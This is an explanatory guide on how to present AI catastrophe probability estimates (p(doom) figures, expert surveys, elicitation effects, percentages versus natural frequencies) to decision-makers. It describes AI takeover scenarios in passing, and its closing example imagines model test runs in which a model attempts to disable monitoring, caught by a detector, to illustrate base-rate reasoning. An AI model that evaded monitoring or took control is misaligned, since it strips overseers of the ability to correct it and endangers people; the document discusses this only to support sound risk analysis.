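# Using familiar comparisons to explain AI catastrophe estimates to decision-makers

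## AI catastrophe estimates and the comparisons used to explain them

An AI catastrophe estimate is the probability that a person or panel assigns to artificial intelligence causing harm on the scale of a million deaths or more. Human extinction is the extreme case and should be named separately, because some published figures cover only extinction and others include events that most people would survive. These estimates reached the general news in the autumn of 2026, and people who brief ministers, legislators, officials and company boards now have to explain them to listeners with no training in probability. Briefers often compare them to something the listener already knows, such as a coin toss, a lightning strike, a reactor meltdown or an aircraft that might crash. A *familiar-scale comparison* is any device that explains an unfamiliar probability or quantity in this way.

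Psychologists and statisticians have tested such comparisons for decades, mostly on risks from medicine, chemicals and nuclear power. Many of those risks have a record of past cases, but AI catastrophe does not, and informed people's estimates of its probability differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more. It is therefore unclear whether the older findings apply to AI.

### Current estimates

People in the AI industry call a personal estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe p(doom), short for "probability of doom". According to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, brought the idea to a wide audience in September 2026 with a post about the chance that AI kills all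 humans within a decade. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* was one of many reports on the post.

In October, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind research scientist, gave an estimate at a summit, which EconoTimes covered in *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). At Thanksgiving, Nikola Jurkovic of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, published an open letter to family members. Faisal's *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (2026) quotes the letter. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, gave several estimates in November. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports his one-year estimate.

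Christiano's estimates are for an "AI takeover", which is different from extinction. Wells (2026) reports the definition in *Driverless*: AI systems with their own goals run things on Earth as humans do today, and a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but the definition does not require it.

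*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk and surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each figure is based on answers from between 34 and 163 people. Assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

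The Delphi experts did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, and their 18 figures cannot simply be added up because the outcomes are probably correlated. Experts could rate an outcome as a catastrophe on the basis of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. A 10% chance of "catastrophe" in this study is therefore not a 10% chance of a million deaths. The financial threshold looks low beside the other two. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and a separate expert panel expects them to keep rising even if AI progress is slow, which would take the cumulative total past $100 billion before 2030. It is unclear whether the Delphi experts would have called that a catastrophe.

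The separate panel belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict rare and distant events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers given in May and June 2026 by AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of highly accurate short-range forecasts). They considered a far stricter event than the Delphi experts did: a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people) within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced AIRO, a dashboard whose headline figure is the median of four leading language models' forecasts for a similar event.

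| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic, November 2026 | Humanity destroyed or disempowered | To the end of 2030 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | "Similar to that of a coin toss" | Faisal |
| Alex Turner, October 2026 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | None stated | One in three | EconoTimes |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% | Tom's Hardware |
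| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None stated; "significantly more" if developers race | About 10% | Constantin |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | "Catastrophic outcome" | None stated | None stated | 10–25% | Scribner |
| Delphi experts (mean), late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, the highest of the 24 risks | Five years, to 2030 | Business as usual; in brackets, with cost-effective safety measures | 21.5% (12%) | Saeri and colleagues |
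| Expert panel (median), mid-2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | None | 0.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The same panel | The same | By 2030 | Slow AI progress; in brackets, rapid progress | 0.08% (1%) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AIRO language models (median), September 2026 | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity | To the end of 2030 | None | 0.47% | Forecasting Research Institute |

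Jurkovic's coin-toss estimate is about 600 times the panel's 0.08%, or nearly three *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten) higher, though both periods end in 2030. The gap is wider for a single year, with AIRO's figure for a catastrophe within twelve months at 0.01%, a thousandth of Christiano's for a takeover. These gaps partly reflect disagreement about AI and partly reflect differences in the events being estimated. A takeover that left most people alive would count for Christiano and Jurkovic but not for the panel. Estimates from the same group also vary widely with the event. The panel's median expert gives 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and 2% to one that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date.

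The spread also limits how much of the research on risk communication a briefer can use. Much of that research deals with risks of one in a thousand, one in a million or less, which listeners struggle to tell apart. The lower rows of the table have the same problem, but "one in three" is easy to picture. A listener who resists that figure probably doubts that the speaker could know it.

Outliers widen the range further. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put p(doom) at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, declines to give a number and calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

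The split is not new. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists were more pessimistic about AI than superforecasters, and four months of argument moved neither side much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers a smaller 2023 exercise with 22 people who disagreed. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both exercises predate every model in current use, so a briefer should not present their figures as what experts think today.

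Estimates tend to lose their events, periods and conditions when they are repeated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's ten-year period correctly but changes it to "by 2030" a few lines later. The Irish Times' headline, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), gives the same date, while CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives none. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over ten years would mean about 1% a year and a little over 4% by the end of 2030, so "10% by 2030" more than doubles the estimated risk for that period.

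News reports can also drop an estimate's conditions or change its timeframe. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) turns Jurkovic's "similar to that of a coin toss" into a percentage and leaves the proviso about a slowdown out of the headline. Christiano spoke of "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes the remark in full but opens the article by calling a coin toss perhaps the best odds available over the next year or so. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) keeps the condition but attaches the figure to three years. Specialists make similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, whereas Scribner reports it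 as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome".

### Probabilities with nothing to count

A doctor's statement that a drug gives 3% of patients a rash is based on a count of patients. Those patients are the *reference class*, the set of similar cases from which a frequency comes. Counting a different class, such as patients over 70, gives a different frequency.

There is no record of other civilisations building superhuman AI, so forecasters can't calculate how often doing so leads to catastrophe. They can look to substitutes, such as the record of earlier dangerous technologies or cases in which a more capable group displaced a weaker one, but these suggest opposite conclusions about the risk, and no rule settles which category AI belongs to. The figures in the table are therefore *single-event probabilities*, or degrees of belief that one particular event will happen. Saeri and colleagues caution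 that their results "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

A degree of belief still has a definite meaning. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance of happening would be equally willing to bet on that event or on drawing the one red ball, blindfolded, from a bag of ten, if the prize were the same. This thought experiment works less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the prize. The probability of a single event is also hard to check. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which was to tie each one to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a forecast of everyone's death. One way around this is to forecast smaller losses of life and money as well, since people can observe those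 and they may be informative about the larger risks. AIRO includes such forecasts.

Shendruk objects that the 10% estimate sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, partly agrees. Scribner quotes him giving his own range of 10–20% and saying that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". Shendruk is right that the estimate is not based on a count of past events. That does not show that such estimates are meaningless, since governments prepare for wars and financial crises using the same kind of judgement. But it does make familiar comparisons risky, because coin flips and lightning strikes have known long-run frequencies, and comparing a guess to either makes the guess look like a measurement.

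### Four kinds of comparison

The mildest kind of comparison only rewrites the number. "10%", "one in ten" and "10 out of 100" are *number formats* for the same probability, and Turner's "one in three" is an AI example. The coin toss is a borderline case because it names a familiar event, but most listeners hear it as 50%, as the Deccan Chronicle did.

A *comparison event* is a familiar event with a stated probability, placed beside the risk. Death by lightning is a common example. Tom's Hardware compared Hubinger's figure to the New York Jets' chance of reaching the American football playoffs, and said the Jets' chance was slightly higher. This helps only readers who know how poor the Jets' chances are. Sometimes the speaker ranks the two without giving a probability for the familiar event, as LeCun does with nuclear war. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports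 a lecture in Toronto where Christiano did this with causes of death, telling the audience that an AI accident was the most likely one for most people in the room. To judge that claim, a listener needs to know roughly how likely people are to die of heart disease or cancer, and over what period, but the claim gives neither.

An *analogy* compares a risk to a whole situation, including any number in it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The phrase gives no probability, but it describes the companies as gamblers who choose to stake something that belongs to other people, before the listener has heard any evidence. Comparisons to boarding an unsafe aircraft or playing Russian roulette are also analogies, and they include a number.

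The fourth kind leaves the probability alone and restates the size of the harm, or of the benefit from preventing it. This is a *re-expression of magnitude*. Jurkovic's warning of an event "much more disruptive than COVID" is one. Another comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, a 0.1% cut in the probability of extinction becomes more than eight million expected lives saved. *Expected deaths* are the probability of an event multiplied by the number it would kill, so the sum is

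0.001 × 8.2 billion people ≈ 8.2 million.

The comparison holds only if "0.1%" means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a drop from 10% to 9.9%. A listener who reads it as a tenth of a percent of the existing risk, a drop from 10% to 9.99%, should get 820,000 instead. The wording allows both readings, and the vivid figure at the end makes the ambiguity easy to miss.

### Understanding, feeling and responding

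Whether any of these comparisons works depends on what the briefer wants from it, because it can do well on one of three measures and badly on another. *Comprehension* is the ability to restate the number, rank it or calculate with it correctly. *Perceived likelihood* is how probable the event seems to a person, which researchers usually measure on a rating scale. *Sensitivity* is how much a person's response changes when the stated probability or magnitude changes.

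In an invented example, a briefer explains a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 to parliamentary staff. Half of them read only the percentage. The other half read "3 in 1,000" next to a drawing of a full thousand-seat theatre with three audience members in red. Everyone then says whether the risk is larger or smaller than 1 in 200. The drawing improves comprehension, with 85% of those who saw it answering correctly, compared with 55% of those who saw the percentage.

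Next, everyone rates from 0 to 10 how likely the catastrophe feels, and does the same for a banking crisis that the briefing puts at 2% over the same years. Both groups give the banking crisis a 3, but the percentage readers give the catastrophe a 2 and the theatre readers give it a 6. The theatre readers' ratings are distorted because they put the two events in the wrong order. The 6 alone is not an error, since no rating is the correct one for 0.3%. Most of these readers could work out from the briefing that the banking crisis is nearly seven times as probable, yet the catastrophe still feels likelier to them, perhaps because they have been looking at three people in red.

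Two more groups read the same texts with the risk ten times higher, at 3%, shown as thirty red figures in the theatre version. The percentage group gives a rating of 4, compared with 2 at the lower risk, and recommends a larger budget for prevention. The theatre group gives the same rating, 6, and recommends the same budget as the earlier theatre group. A briefer who had checked only whether the staff could handle the number would have chosen the theatre version.

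### Who decides, and what they decide

Decision-makers control different things. Ministers and finance officials decide how much public money goes to safety research, testing and emergency planning. Legislators and regulators decide what a developer must do before it releases a system. Company boards, and governments above them, decide whether to slow or pause development. All of these decisions were still open in late 2026. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security can prevent theft, which could take six to twelve months. Turner wants a slower pace for the largest training runs, and Jurkovic wants strict international rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

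The right number to present depends on the decision. Someone who allocates money needs to know how much a measure would lower the probability of catastrophe and at what cost, not just how high the probability is. The Delphi study partly provides this information. Its estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% when experts assumed cost-effective safety measures, although each expert could imagine different measures. A regulator may need to know only whether the risk exceeds a limit. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. If so, the difference between 10% and 20% hardly matters to that regulator.

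Decision-makers considering a pause need to know the probability of the same event over the same period with and without the pause. Published estimates seldom give both. The closest pair in the table is the panel's 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress, but AI happening to advance slowly is different from governments halting it, and rivals may use a halt to catch up. Harford describes strategic planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't consider whether mainframes or laptops would meet it. Similarly, a board that asks for p(doom) and gets a well-explained 10% can understand the number without knowing whether a six-month delay would change it.

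## Checking how the estimate was obtained

*Elicitation* is the procedure for getting a probability from a person, including the wording of the question and the scale for the answer. Changing the procedure has shifted the public's estimates of extinction risk from AI by a factor of several hundred thousand. That is far larger than the 600-fold gap between Jurkovic's coin toss and the expert panel's lowest figure. A briefer who doesn't check the procedure may end up explaining a number that reflects the survey form more than anyone's view of AI.

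### The same people, two answers

The evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues describe. Besides superforecasters and specialists, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online. These respondents answered in percentages, and their median estimates were a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' medians and the specialists'. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, remembers thinking that the team could have "just asked random people on the internet".

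The organisers then went back to the same sample with a new form. It listed ten comparison events with their probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Below the list, respondents filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median for extinction from AI was now 1 in 30 million. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate had fallen by a factor of

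30,000,000 ÷ 50 = 600,000.

The median estimate for extinction from any cause went from 1 in 20 when people answered in percentages to 1 in 15 million when they answered in 1-in-X form, a factor of 750,000. For extinction from AI, with 8.2 billion people alive, the percentage answer implies 164 million expected deaths and the 1-in-X answer implies about 270. The budget an official could justify would range from almost nothing to almost any amount, depending on which answer they used.

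The ratio between the two risks changed little. The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in the 1-in-X format. These are ratios of medians, so individuals may have been less consistent, but they suggest that people could roughly rank AI among threats to humanity but had very little idea what probability to give it.

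Part of the explanation is probably *anchoring*, the pull of a number a person has just seen on the next number they give. It could have affected answers on both forms. Someone who finds extinction very unlikely and has to write a percentage may put 1 or 2, the smallest whole numbers available. Someone who has just read about the chances of being struck by lightning or of a newborn becoming president may give odds in the millions. In a further survey the organisers removed the rarest comparison events from the list, and Karger says that several people picked the lowest probability still on it. He isn't sure whether they were badly calibrated or were using the bottom of the list to mean "very unlikely".

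Experienced officials can have the same trouble. Karger paraphrases a podcast in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI causes human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic. The journalist asked whether that meant zero, and Khan said no, maybe 15%. A listener who heard only the number would think she was pessimistic.

### Separating the format from the examples

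The new form changed two things at once: the number format, and the presence of comparison events. Either could have lowered the answers. To separate them, researchers would assign people at random to one of four forms, of which the tournament supplies two:

| | No comparison events | Ten comparison events |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | 2% | No data |
| **1 in X** | No data | 1 in 30 million |

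Comparing answers across a row would show the effect of the examples, and comparing them down a column would show the effect of the format. Random assignment would also deal with the smaller problem that everyone who gave a 1-in-X answer was answering for the second time.

The two effects need not multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the examples alone lowered the median from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000, and the format alone lowered it to 1 in 500. Multiplying the two effects gives 1 in 50,000. The remaining factor of 600, down to 1 in 30 million, would appear only when people had both a format that makes tiny answers easy to write and examples that make them look reasonable.

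In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post that announced the tournament's results, readers argued about whether the change in format or the change in examples mattered more. One expected the format to matter more, because people hear odds in connection with lotteries and percentages in connection with elections. To that reader, "0.1%" sounds low and "one in a thousand" sounds high. Another suspected the examples and proposed a test. Half the sample would see rare events in percentages, such as lightning at 0.0003%, and the other half would see common events as odds, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). The group that saw rare events should give lower estimates if the examples drive the answers, and the group that saw odds should do so if the format does.

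Older experiments suggest that the response scale and the comparison events can both affect an estimate. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three experiments in which participants judged the likelihood of hazards on different numeric scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected the size of their estimates. The experiments also tested *risk ladders*, scales that show a risk among comparison events, which researchers had mostly studied as a way to explain risks rather than to help people estimate them. Showing participants a ladder or a set of comparison events did not weaken the effect of the response scale or make their estimates agree better with their ratings on other kinds of scale. Comparison events did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but estimates for more common hazards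 changed less.

If the same pattern holds for AI, filling in the missing cells of the table would show that the format affects answers whether or not people see examples, and that examples lower the answers further. The lower answers would not necessarily be more accurate. Death statistics can show whether people overestimate a familiar hazard, but no such statistic exists for extinction from AI. The second form brought the public closer to the true risk if that risk is one in a million, but took them much further from it if it is 10%, because their answer of 2% was already too low.

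There is a standard description of how people come to overstate small probabilities. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) gives it as

p̂ = λ⁻¹(γλ(p) + β), where λ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Here *p* is the actual probability, *p̂* is the perceived probability, and researchers fit γ and β to people's responses. The function λ converts a probability to the logarithm of its odds. When γ is below 1, the formula shrinks the ratio between any two odds. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0, the perceived odds are the square root of the actual odds, so 1 in a million seems like about 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 seems like about 1 in 100, and the hundredfold difference between them shrinks to tenfold. More recent theories attribute the distortion to noise in how the brain represents probabilities, and some emphasise that perceived probabilities drift away from 0 and 1.

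Running the formula backwards to "correct" a 2% estimate of AI risk to something much smaller would require a value of γ for beliefs about AI, which nobody can fit without knowing the true probabilities. It would also assume that the respondent had perceived a small true probability, but people disagree about how large that probability is.

### Whether experts would shift as much

Briefers usually quote specialists and superforecasters on AI risk rather than the public. In the tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. The specialists' figure is close to the one the public abandoned, which raises the question of whether specialists would abandon it too.

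An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity under its post, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants. Most of the specialists already held considered views, so the form would matter less to them, and superforecasters should be more comfortable with probabilities than educated members of the public. The critic who had raised the problem agreed but pointed out that the employee hadn't specified how much smaller the effect would be. If the second form lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and specialists' by four, both medians would be near 1 in 300,000, the lifetime risk of death by lightning.

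Some of the tournament's data seem to support the employee. The median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so that group could give very small numbers on a percentage scale. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the public's median for 2030 was also very small, at 0.001%, and the public's figure for 2100 still fell sharply on the second form.

The argument from considered views also has a weakness, because a specialist's view may rest on a number that someone else published. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about exchanges in which a specialist based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk from AI over about a century at 10%. In Karger's account, a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. The tournament's background material also included earlier expert estimates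 where they existed. Relying on such numbers would make specialists' estimates more consistent from one form of the question to another without making them more accurate.

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried comparison events on either group. Until someone does, a briefer can reasonably expect the form to affect experts less than the public, but has no basis for saying that its effect on experts is small.

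### Better ways to ask

*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes similar difficulties among medical experts on cancer of the oesophagus. The researchers first asked them to mark probabilities on a horizontal line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The experts were uncomfortable with so few reference points, and when they had to mark several probabilities on one line, they seemed to space the marks to look nice. Imagining frequencies was no easier, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands and picturing a hundred patients with a particular set of characteristics was demanding or impossible. Lotteries, which work like the bet on a red ball described earlier, took too long and often involved situations too rare or unethical to imagine. Even so, these experts were reasoning about a known disease, and AI forecasters have no equivalent.

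Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes how the institute planned to address the problem after the tournament. People usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. One plan was to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike, instead of asking for a number. Another was to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves on tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth.

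The results could affect policy directly, because if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, some advocates of the precautionary principle would treat a forecast of 0.000001% as though it were 0.001%, a thousand times higher. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post, accepted this in theory but thought that people mostly err by saying 0.001% when they believe something far smaller. Pinsent also suggested asking for estimates in steps, with respondents first choosing an order of magnitude (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say) and then narrowing it down, which would avoid relying on what they know about lightning.

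By the time of the 2024 interview, the institute's collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on low and moderate probabilities. A few hundred people had taken part, and some methods were producing more accurate forecasts than others, though Karger did not yet know whether the result would hold up. Experiments like this need events whose true rates are known. Karger demonstrated the idea on the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez moved to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000. The comparison raised and improved Rodriguez's estimate, but Karger said nobody yet knew whether it would do so on average.

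Researchers can also score forecasts of one-off events if the events resolve soon. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes four tournaments that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015, partly to find the best ways of eliciting beliefs from crowds. A typical question, released in September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. Questions about elections and bee stings are very different from questions about human extinction. Karger hopes to narrow the gap with intermediate questions, such as a random person's chance of being killed by lightning fifty years from now, where past data exist but new technology may have made them less relevant. A method that keeps its advantage as the data become less relevant would be a better candidate for questions about AI than one that works only on accident statistics.

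### Questions to ask about an estimate

A briefer should start by finding the exact wording of the question. In the tournament, "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, a loss of about 99.99994% of humanity. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on the Morris post, guesses that many forecasters were really thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99%. At 99.99%, some 800,000 people would survive. Even the organisation that wrote a question can describe it wrongly. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a report on its panel of AI experts after a reader complained that it misrepresented one of the questions.

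The response scale also needs checking. In the Delphi study, an expert with no idea of the answer who spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels of harm would have put 20% on catastrophe, and the highest average for catastrophe was 21.5%. This doesn't prove that the scale inflated the results, and the experts did lower their figures when they assumed safety measures. But a briefer who wants to rely on the 21.5% should check whether experts give a similar figure when asked only about catastrophe.

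Verbal scales raise a different problem, which is that nobody can confidently convert the answers into numbers when a self-described optimist can mean 15%. According to *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, an estimated 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely" when pollsters at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used a verbal scale. The pollsters later asked for percentages instead.

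The examples or earlier estimates the forecaster saw also matter. Suppose a briefer takes the public's 1 in 30 million and tells a minister that people consider extinction from AI a hundred times less likely than death by lightning. The arithmetic is right, but the survey gave those people lightning as an example when they chose the number, so the comparison partly reflects the survey form. A briefer who reuses a comparison event from the elicitation should say that it appeared there.

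Finally, a briefer should find out who answered and who dropped out. Karger calls the tournament's experts a convenience sample, meaning they were available and willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which existential risk is a common concern. Roughly half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suggested that experts who volunteer for such an unusual project may also be unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, which would raise their estimates.

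A personal estimate such as Hubinger's or Turner's may have no survey form to inspect, but the briefer can ask the person for the probability again some days later, this time as "1 in X" and without a reminder of the original percentage. If someone who said 2% now says 1 in 10,000, the minister should hear both numbers.

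## Choosing between percentages, frequencies and "1 in X"

A briefer can give a minister the same estimate as 0.5%, 5 in 1,000 or 1 in 200. Guides to risk communication often recommend frequencies as easier to understand than percentages, but most of the evidence comes from a harder task, in which people had to combine several numbers to work out what a medical test result meant. There is little evidence that frequencies make a single number, such as Hubinger's 10%, easier to understand. The format can still change perceived likelihood, and "1 in X" seems to raise it the most.

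### Why counts help

*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) adapts the standard example, a problem about breast-cancer screening, from earlier work. A woman of forty who goes for routine screening has a 1% probability of breast cancer. The probability of a positive mammogram is 80% if she has cancer and 9.6% if she doesn't. If her mammogram is positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

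In an earlier study, 95 out of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%. The correct answer is 7.8%. Cancer is so rare among these women that false alarms from the healthy majority far outnumber the true positives. The physicians had neglected the *base rate*, which is how common the condition is before anyone sees the test result (here, 1%). Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, brings it back in:

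p(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078,

where the vertical bar means "given".

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage then imagine an old physician in a society without writing, who has seen 1,000 people in a lifetime of practice. Ten of them had a certain disease, and eight of those ten showed a symptom. Of the 990 who did not have the disease, 95 showed the same symptom. When a new patient turns up with it, the physician needs only two of these counts:

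8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 0.078.

The counts in this sum already reflect the base rate. The physician has seen only eight ill people with the symptom because only ten people were ill. Counts like these, which all come from one population and have not been rescaled to "80% of the ill" and "9.6% of the healthy", are *natural frequencies*. Rescaling removes the information about how many people were ill, so anyone who starts from the percentages has to multiply the base rate back in.

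Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this type to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student solved every problem twice, a week apart and in different formats. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right, allowing for rounding, and the written working showed a valid method. Students succeeded 16% of the time when they received the usual three numbers as probabilities and 46% of the time when they received them as natural frequencies. Other versions stated how many people test positive and how many both test positive and have the disease, leaving less to calculate. Success then rose to 28% with probabilities and 50% with frequencies.

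In a second study, 15 students attempted problems, half of which gave probabilities for one person ("the probability is 1%") and half percentages of a group ("1% of women"). The group wording produced 60 valid solutions and the single-person wording 66, out of 540 attempts each. So mentioning a group does not help on its own. A briefer who rewrites a test result as "1% of runs" and "90% of dangerous runs" leaves the listener with the same difficult calculation.

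### How much they help

Natural frequencies also helped in later studies, but scores were lower. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs in which 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. About three quarters of people therefore failed even with the easier format. Weber and colleagues examined people's mistakes and found that many had converted the counts back into probabilities, which made the calculation harder.

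McDowell and Jacobs (2016) presented an earlier version of the meta-analysis, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, which covered 90 effects from 30 papers. Natural frequencies had a smaller advantage when both formats came with a picture, and also when both gave the shorter set of numbers. This fits the explanation from arithmetic, because those aids simplify the problem in either format, so using counts simplifies it less.

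Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reached a similar conclusion in *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011), which pooled studies that measured understanding of diagnostic and screening tests. People understood natural frequencies better than percentages, with a standardised mean difference of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93). This measure divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the spread of individual scores, so reviewers can combine studies that used different questions. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.69 means that the average person who saw natural frequencies scored higher than about three quarters of those who saw percentages.

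The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality. They had planned to include policy-makers as well as patients and health professionals, but none of their 35 studies involved policy-makers, and none of the comparisons measured what people went on to do. Professionals and consumers responded similarly, which is weak evidence that policy-makers would too.

Some evidence comes from experienced professionals. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) describes 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21% could work out what a positive mammogram meant from conditional probabilities. After training to translate the probabilities into natural frequencies, 87% could. The improvement came from the training as well as the format, so a briefer who only changes the numbers on a slide should expect less. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (2015), an editorial introducing a collection of studies,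 mentions one in which brief instruction with natural-frequency diagrams made intelligence analysts' estimates more consistent with the rules of probability. In another study in the collection, experienced business managers gained less from natural frequencies than inexperienced business students did.

Asking officials which version they prefer is a poor way to choose, because people who misunderstand an explanation can be about as satisfied with it as those who understand it. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* (2023), almost nobody interpreted the results correctly from percentages, while almost 30% did so from natural frequencies, but the two groups' ratings of how useful the information was did not differ significantly.

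### A detector for dangerous behaviour

Some of the numbers in an AI briefing have the same structure as a mammogram. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer puts a model through 10,000 test runs and 10 of them contain dangerous behaviour, such as an attempt to disable monitoring. An automatic detector flags 90% of the dangerous runs and 1% of the rest. A regulator who hears "the detector catches 90% of dangerous behaviour and has a 1% false-alarm rate" may assume that a flagged run is almost certainly dangerous. The counts give a different impression:

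| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| **Not dangerous** | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| **Total** | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of about 109 flagged runs are dangerous, or roughly 8%. The table also shows that staff would have to review all of the flagged runs to find those 9, and would still miss the tenth dangerous run.

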